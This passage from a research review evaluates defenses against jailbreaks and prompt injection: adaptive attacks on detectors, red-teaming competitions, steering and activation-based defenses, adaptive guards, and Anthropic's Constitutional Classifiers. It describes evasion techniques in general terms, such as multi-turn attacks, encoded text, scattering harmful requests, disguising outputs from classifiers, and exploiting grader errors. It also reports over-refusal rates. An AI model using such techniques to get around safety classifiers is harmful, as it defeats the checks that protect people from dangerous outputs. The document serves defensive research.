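| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73.2 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72.2 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39.2 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 58.8 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 57.7 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39.2 |

Three of the four detectors let through at least 90% of adaptive attacks. PIGuard did better, at 71%, but agents protected by it completed far fewer tasks.

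The gap between the static and adaptive columns is 70 points even with no defense, so it doesn't measure overfitting. On GPT-5 Mini, also with no added defense, the static attack never succeeded, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Most of the gap must therefore come from the strength of the attack. Spotlighting can hardly have overfitted to the static attack on Gemini, because it barely reduced that attack's success.

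Three defenses that were never trained on attacks did about as badly under adaptive attack as most of the trained ones. Spotlighting marks part of the model's input, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, and MELON runs the model twice and compares the results. None has training data to overfit to, although their designers may have tuned them on particular benchmarks.

The MELON results also give a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense. On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker wasn't told about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Greater search effort and feedback from the target added 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the defense added another 19.

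A better sign of overfitting is a defense that helps against familiar attacks but not against others. MetaSecAlign showed this pattern in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Compared with ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered the static ASR from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive ASR only from 100% to 96%. This result is still ambiguous, because any defense has little room to show a benefit against an attack that nearly always succeeds. MetaSecAlign did make the search harder, raising the median number of queries from 14 to 37. For circuit breakers, the study doesn't allow this comparison because it gives no result for the same attack on the undefended model.

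### Many people against one algorithm

Nasr and colleagues also held a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants collectively beat every challenge, including all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those 29.

This comparison resembles the Scale AI study, but it tested prompt injection on AgentDojo, not jailbreaks, and counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. Pooling many people's attempts raises the success rate just as repeated tries do. The automated search had one run per scenario, with up to 800 queries. Its results varied a lot, so Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped it significantly. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* found a similar advantage from pooling variants of an automated attack. In the Scale AI study, by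 contrast, at most three people attacked each request.

The gap is much smaller for individual participants. Only three of them attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Participants also divided their effort unevenly among the scenarios, and they didn't know that a defense might be present. The competition is good evidence that a large group of motivated people will get past a defense, but weak evidence that a typical red-teamer is better than a well-designed search.

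### Turns, effort and grading

Adapting to the defense is only one way a new attack can be stronger. On Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues ran adaptive versions of GCG against their own steering defense. The defense's StrongREJECT score rose from 7.10 to 12.55, and to 15.54 when the attack also used the defense's internal signals. Both increases are much smaller than the 27 points AlphaSteer lost on unseen families, though the defenses differ and GCG may not be the best attack for an adaptive test.

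Unequal effort can easily distort comparisons between attack families. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests with the same limits on turns, retries and other resources. Under these limits, the ranking of the attacks changed substantially, and some lost much of their advantage. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that shared datasets and judges don't equalize resources, because many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings. Even *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, which adopts explicit fairness rules, allows 5 queries per run for one class of template attacks and 36 for another.

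Comparing scores within each column of the AlphaSteer table avoids this problem. TAP scores higher than FewShot in nearly every row, which could reflect a larger budget. But TAP's drop from 36.72 to 7.20 when the remaining families are added to the training data is a comparison between two scores for the same attack.

Grading raises similar difficulties. Zhang and colleagues gave the same attack outputs to different judges and found that measured success changed substantially, because the judges drew the line between partial and full success in different places. An adaptive attack that optimizes a score can also exploit errors in the scoring. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, where the attacking model learned to earn a high score without showing anything meaningful about the defense. Static attacks cannot adapt to scoring errors, so an unchecked judge could exaggerate the difference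 between static and adaptive results.

It is harder to tell whether extra turns make an attacker stronger. Song and colleagues compared multi-turn conversations to single-turn attacks with the same harmful goals and found that the conversations exposed more weaknesses on the first try. But a different program wrote the single-turn attacks, so the number of turns wasn't the only difference. Ha and colleagues' tests of condensed conversations also suggest that successful attacks often don't need the extra turns.

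A conversation is also a kind of input that single-turn training leaves out, so a failure on conversations could come from overfitting as well as from a stronger attacker. Comparing results with and without the defense helps to separate the two. If extra turns only made the attacker stronger, a defense should still block a similar share of the attacks that succeed without it. Circuit breakers blocked a far smaller share against Crescendo than in their original single-turn tests. Crescendo often failed even on the undefended model, so saturation can't explain the loss. Even allowing for the differences between the two studies, some of the loss is probably due to overfitting.

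The same approach would clarify the Scale AI results. Researchers could train two versions of a defense, one with some of the human conversations added to its training data and one without, then replay other red-teamers' conversations against both. The difference in attack success would measure the effect of coverage, which the original study couldn't separate from the red-teamers' other advantages.

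### Static tests and unlimited attackers

Nasr and colleagues argue that static tests encourage overfitting. Developers build known attacks into a defense and rely on machine learning to generalize from them, but the public collections are small, and new attacks will keep appearing that differ from anything in them. A system that handles only familiar cases still has some value in most uses of machine learning, but in security the attacker can look for the cases it doesn't handle. A low ASR on a public benchmark may therefore reflect the benchmark's limited coverage more than the defense's strength.

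The held-out tests support the first part of this argument, at least for AlphaSteer and Fomin's probes. The last part doesn't depend on overfitting, because an attacker can also search for weak spots in a defense that has learned no shortcuts.

Critics can fairly object that testing against an attacker with almost unlimited resources reveals little about practical protection. Nasr and colleagues say they set out to learn whether defenses can be broken, not how hard it is. They also accept that detectors help block unsophisticated attacks. In their tests on Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of queries in successful attacks from 13 to 46. That difference matters in practice, because a service that suspended accounts after 20 suspicious prompts would stop many attackers when the median is 46 and far fewer when it is 13.

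Nasr and colleagues answer that a defense offers no real security if a few days of computing time can defeat it. One attacker's long search may also produce a prompt that thousands of others can copy. The value of making attacks modestly harder depends largely on the harm. It could substantially reduce everyday misuse such as spam or harassment, where the total number of successes matters, but a single success might be enough when an attacker wants help with a biological weapon.

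## Training on wider or continually renewed attacks

If narrow training data produces a narrow defense, developers can widen the data or keep adding to it as new attacks appear. Either way, someone still decides what the added examples look like, so good test results are evidence against overfitting only if the test attacks differ from anything the developers had in mind.

### Broader generated data

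One way to widen the training data is to enlarge A, the set of attacks that adversarial training can reach. R2D2 searched only over token strings, and latent adversarial training searched only over changes to activations. *MixAT* (2025) trains on both text attacks and continuous attacks, which change the numbers inside the model instead of the words. It reports better robustness than earlier methods across a wide range of attacks and attributes this to covering the possible attacks more completely. This explanation fits the AlphaSteer results, but it means that an attack neither search can reach might still succeed.

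Developers can also train on the long conversations that most refusal training leaves out. *X-Teaming* (2025) generated 30,695 of them for a dataset called XGuard-Train, starting from 10,000 plain harmful requests in WildJailbreak. For each request, a planning model planned two to five attacks with different personas and contexts. An attacker model carried them out against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and revised its messages when an attempt moved further from its goal. The resulting jailbreaks averaged about five turns. The researchers then replaced the harmful answers with refusals.

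*TRACE* (2026) describes the training of two defenses on such conversations, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. X-Guard learned from 20,000 XGuard-Train conversations mixed with 10,000 examples from a general training set. Red-Queen-Guard learned from 11,200 pairs of better and worse answers, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote the better ones.

The same team released each of these defenses alongside an attack. XGuard-Train's conversations all come from one planner and one attacker, so a low ASR against new X-Teaming attacks, like R2D2's low ASR against GCG, would only show robustness to the kind of attack used in training. Crescendo or human conversations would be a better test. X-Guard may also over-refuse, because its training data, unlike WildJailbreak, include no harmless examples written in the style of the attacks.

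In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) varied the format of their examples instead of collecting more. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, a log of an agent using tools, and a log of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned a small guard model to represent all versions of a case similarly. Because every version of a case has the same label, format is less useful as a shortcut for predicting the label.

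On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules, the guard's F1 score rose by 56.6, 60.5 and 18.3 points. On ordinary prompts and answers, it fell by only 0.35 points on average. To gain 60.5 points, the original guard must have scored below 40, so part of the improvement may come from learning to do the task at all. The training data also included agent logs, although not in the test's log format. These results are good evidence of generalization across formats, but they come from fixed benchmarks, where nobody was trying to get past the guard.

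### Simulated jailbroken activations

Chen and colleagues' held-out test showed that AlphaSteer depends on the attack families it was trained on. They also propose a defense that simulates the activations jailbreaks might produce and learns to push them toward refusal, without training on any actual jailbreaks.

A small network f assigns a number to any set of activations h, with higher values for activations that lead to refusals. While the model runs, the defense repeatedly moves the activations in the direction that raises this number fastest:

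h ← h + η∇f(h), repeated 20 times

Here ∇f(h) is the gradient of f, and η sets the size of each step. To simulate a jailbreak, the researchers start from h_r, the activations for a plain harmful request that the model refuses, and add a vector:

h_adv = h_r + R·v

The direction v determines the kind of change and R its size. Too small a change leaves the refusal in place, and too large a change makes the model write nonsense. Training alternates between two steps:

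1. In the inner step, f stays fixed. The researchers search for 512 directions that have large, consistent and varied effects on later layers, and that lead to places where ∇f is small, so the defense barely corrects them.
2. In the outer step, the directions stay fixed. The researchers update f so that its gradient is large around the simulated jailbreaks and close to zero around harmless activations.

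Like LAT, this method searches for harmful changes to activations, but it doesn't aim at a particular harmful answer. Chen and colleagues also tried aiming at a fixed compliant opening. The simulated activations then covered only a few attack families well, and robustness was worse. They measured coverage of a family as

coverage = ‖Ph‖² / ‖h‖²

where P projects a simulated activation h onto the ten main directions of the family's real activations. They averaged this over the 20 simulated activations that matched each family best, so high coverage shows that some simulations came close to real jailbreaks, not that they filled the whole region. The researchers themselves treat it as a proxy and not as proof of why the defense works.

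The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over six attack families, then the percentage of borderline but harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused. Lower is better for both. AlphaSteer was trained on all six families.

| Model | No defense | Circuit breakers | AlphaSteer | Simulated activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.93 / 7.4 | 3.85 / 49.0 | 5.38 / 24.4 | 4.01 / 16.6 |
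| Mistral 7B | 59.72 / 1.7 | 5.42 / 83.3 | 5.86 / 25.6 | 5.26 / 20.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.27 / 4.6 | 5.70 / 35.5 | 4.48 / 25.5 | 4.46 / 23.3 |

The paper's abstract reports attack success rates of "mostly below 5%". Ten of the 18 individual StrongREJECT scores are below 5, though these scores are not strictly success rates. All six scores for PAIR and TAP are above 5.

Even so, this is strong evidence of transfer. On Mistral, AlphaSteer averaged 32.3 on the other five attack families when trained only on GCG, while the new defense averaged 4.9 without training on any jailbreaks. The new defense also refuses fewer borderline prompts than the other two defenses, though far more than the undefended models.

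The attacks were not used in training, but they may have influenced the choice of settings. More correction steps lower the attack scores but raise over-refusal. Chen and colleagues chose 20 steps after comparing attack scores on HarmBench with over-refusal on OR-Bench, and their main results use the same benchmarks. They also trained on 500 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, so over-refusal could be higher on borderline prompts from other sources.

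All six families are well-known automated attacks, and the experiments include no human red-teamers or multi-turn conversations. Chen and colleagues warn that their simulations may not reach the activations produced by ciphers and other encoded text. Long conversations could pose a similar problem. The simulations start from plain harmful requests, but in successful Crescendo conversations, a probe classified the activations for harmful answers as harmless.

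### AdaptiveGuard

Another approach is to assume that new attacks will get through and try to learn from them quickly. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) began by testing Meta's LlamaGuard-8B on 100 unsafe prompts, first as written and then disguised in three ways.

| Form of the prompt | Blocked by LlamaGuard-8B |
|---|---|
| Plain | 72% |
| Template | 50% |
| Embedded in code | 20% |
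| Encoded text | 12% |

The same 100 requests appear in every row, so harder requests can't explain the drop. But overfitting may be only part of the explanation. A guard might detect harm in any text it can read and still miss an encoded request it can't decode.

AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier with 137 million parameters that also watches for unfamiliar prompts. It represents each prompt x as a list of numbers, f(x), and measures the distance to the average safe and average unsafe prompt in its training data:

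distance to class c = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the training prompts vary. If x is too far from both averages, the system treats it as a possible new attack and updates the classifier on it.

With the best threshold, the detector caught 95.5% of prompts from ten known attack types, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. But the task may have been easier than it sounds, because the detector could have learned to react to length or odd formatting. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary prompts of under 100 characters, while many jailbreak templates are much longer. They also used 17,176 examples from a public jailbreak collection to teach the detector what unfamiliar prompts look like.

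AdaptiveGuard needed a median of only two updates, of one prompt each, to reach its best blocking rate on an attack type, while LlamaGuard needed four. A single copy updated on all ten types in turn blocked every test prompt. However, the prompts used for updating and testing came from the same attack type, so the experiment doesn't test whether the updates help against types the model hasn't seen. Two examples are probably enough for a model to learn to recognize a template, but not to learn what makes a request harmful.

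The over-refusal test also misses the most likely problem, which is that the guard may block harmless prompts disguised in the same ways as the attacks. Every prompt in the updates was unsafe, and the test included no harmless prompts in those disguises. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, five points above LlamaGuard's after the same kind of updates, but a guard that had learned to block all encoded text would have scored just as well.

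### Sangfor's production system

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that addresses this problem and runs in a commercial product. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, screens its customers' traffic with a guard model of 1.7 billion parameters. When a new threat gets past it, the company runs a training round:

1. Security staff confirm the failure and supply a description with at least 30 examples.
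2. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they apply the same style to harmful and harmless requests. For a new harmful subject, they write harmless requests about that subject.
3. Other checks remove badly labeled examples. The system then keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
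4. The system trains a fresh guard on the examples kept from all rounds. It deploys the guard if F1 reaches 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with the 40 to 90 hours Sangfor's staff used to need. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

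Ming and colleagues tested every version of the guard on six of these threats, mostly with real customer traffic. Each version had trained on some threats and not yet on others, so the results serve as a natural experiment on held-out attack families. For each threat, the table shows F1 scores for the original guard and for the versions just before and after that threat's round.

| Threat, in order of training | Original | Just before its round | Just after |
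|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For the five threats after the first, training on earlier threats raised F1 by an average of 6.7 points, and the round of training on the threat itself raised it by another 36.3. As with AlphaSteer, adding other families helped a little, but much less than adding the family itself. Three of the six threats are new subjects, not new jailbreak techniques, so some of this gap reflects policies the guard had never learned.

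The guard did generalize within a technique. The researchers also tested it on published attacks that used the same three kinds of jailbreak technique but were not a source of training data, and the final version scored between 92.4 and 97.1. A Sangfor round seems to teach the guard a technique in general, not just the examples that Sangfor's customers sent.

The harmless examples also reduced false alarms. The original guard blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts, while the version trained on role-play blocked 1.7%. Both caught about 97% of the harmful ones. For gambling, the false alarm rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. The final guard's F1 score was no more than a quarter of a point below the original's on any of six general benchmarks.

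Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on their threats. Its detector flagged none of the prompts in the two misinformation categories because they looked ordinary, so AdaptiveGuard didn't update on them. The detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples from the other threats. This comparison comes from a competing team, but it supports the suspicion that the detector responds mainly to unusual form.

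Sangfor's process still starts with a threat that has already got through, and so far it handles only single-turn exchanges. Its test traffic comes from real use, but nobody in the experiment adapted their attacks to the updated guard.

### Constitutional Classifiers and the first human test

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the main example of a defense that was trained on generated data and still worked against human attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude with two safety classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

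The training data start from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers. Programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples. A language model given descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes further attacks, including multi-turn ones.

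This process avoids two shortcuts found in other guards. The same kind of model writes both harmful and harmless text, so writing style is a weaker clue to the label than it was in Apple's pipeline. Some style differences probably remain, because the researchers add harmless text from other sources. They also filter out accidental refusals, which should stop the classifier from treating a refusal as proof of safety.

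The output classifier estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. If y is the correct label for an answer of n tokens, training minimizes

λ × ordinary language-model loss + sum over t from 1 to n of −log p(y | first t tokens)

For the first human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to a paid program run by the security company HackerOne, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a domain. The test had ten target questions and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours, which may be too high.

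None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine did so for more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. They think many of the partial successes exploited the automatic grader by asking for something more innocent or producing very long answers.

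These results aren't comparable with Scale AI's success rates, because Scale AI counted a request as broken if anyone succeeded on it. By that looser standard, people broke all ten of Anthropic's questions, since even the most resistant one was answered at half detail in four reports. Anthropic's red-teamers also had far more time per question than Scale AI's. The program showed that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, not that the classifiers stopped every harmful answer.

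The prototype would also have blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for normal use. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons, which raised refusals on this traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts in a test, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers.

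That set included 5,681 held-out attempts that used techniques absent from the program that disguised the training data. Some of these attempts were designed to get around classifiers. This makes it a better test of generalization than most in the field. However, the researchers had tuned the blocking thresholds on their jailbreak dataset, which may have included these attempts. They found that larger classifiers, more training data and a wider range of disguises generally improved performance. Larger models had smaller generalization gaps when classifying inputs, so small guards may generalize poorly partly because of their size as well as their data.

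### The public challenge

Anthropic ran a public jailbreak challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the guarded model as they tried to pass eight levels. Shortly before the challenge ended, The Decoder (2025) reported an estimated 3,700 hours of effort.

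Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and two used several different jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one universal jailbreak against the first generation. Breaking the classifiers took thousands of hours of collective effort, whereas Scale AI's red-teamers usually needed less than half an hour per successful jailbreak on their four defended models.

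### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports more weaknesses in the first generation. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless material. Others made the model disguise its answer, so the output classifier could not recognize it without seeing the prompt. Such attacks often make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

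The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the compute required by using a lighter classifier to select the exchanges that needed further checking. In the final version, a linear probe on Claude's activations does this first check. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

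Paid red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. The table counts an attack as a high-risk breach if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal breach got the model to answer all eight.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk breaches | Universal breaches | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
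| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The last-generation system in this table refused little traffic and had four universal breaches, each taking 27 hours to find on average. The 2025 prototype had none, but it refused 44% of traffic. Although the two tests used different models and questions, the prototype's heavy over-refusal probably explains much of its success.

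Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the only high-risk breach took 30 hours to find. Its breach rate is the lowest of the four, but with so few breaches the difference could be due to chance. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk breaches, with a roughly 12% chance of one or none. The rates are also harder to compare because the versions guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

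Participants in the paid program found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found about attackers with large budgets.

Refusing 0.05% of production traffic is a very low rate overall, but scientists may be refused more often than the average user. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of traffic concerned the relevant science and all the refusals were in that 1%, the system would block 5% of those requests.

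The 2026 results suggest that the first generation's weaknesses came at least partly from the text its classifiers were given. Cunningham and colleagues trained the exchange classifier on the same kind of synthetic data as before, without special training for its new role. It still had fewer than half as many high-risk breaches per query as the previous generation, although it also used a larger model to check the answers. Synthetic data can evidently support a defense that takes skilled people many hours to breach.

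However, human attacks may have helped train the later classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training, which implies that other red-teamers' work had been. Anthropic also had an easier problem than the developers of RR or LAT. Its constitution covers a few kinds of weapon, and experts can list much of what is harmful and harmless about them. HarmBench also includes harassment, misinformation and fraud, where the same sentence can be harmful or harmless depending on who reads it. The human tests of Constitutional Classifiers did not cover those subjects.
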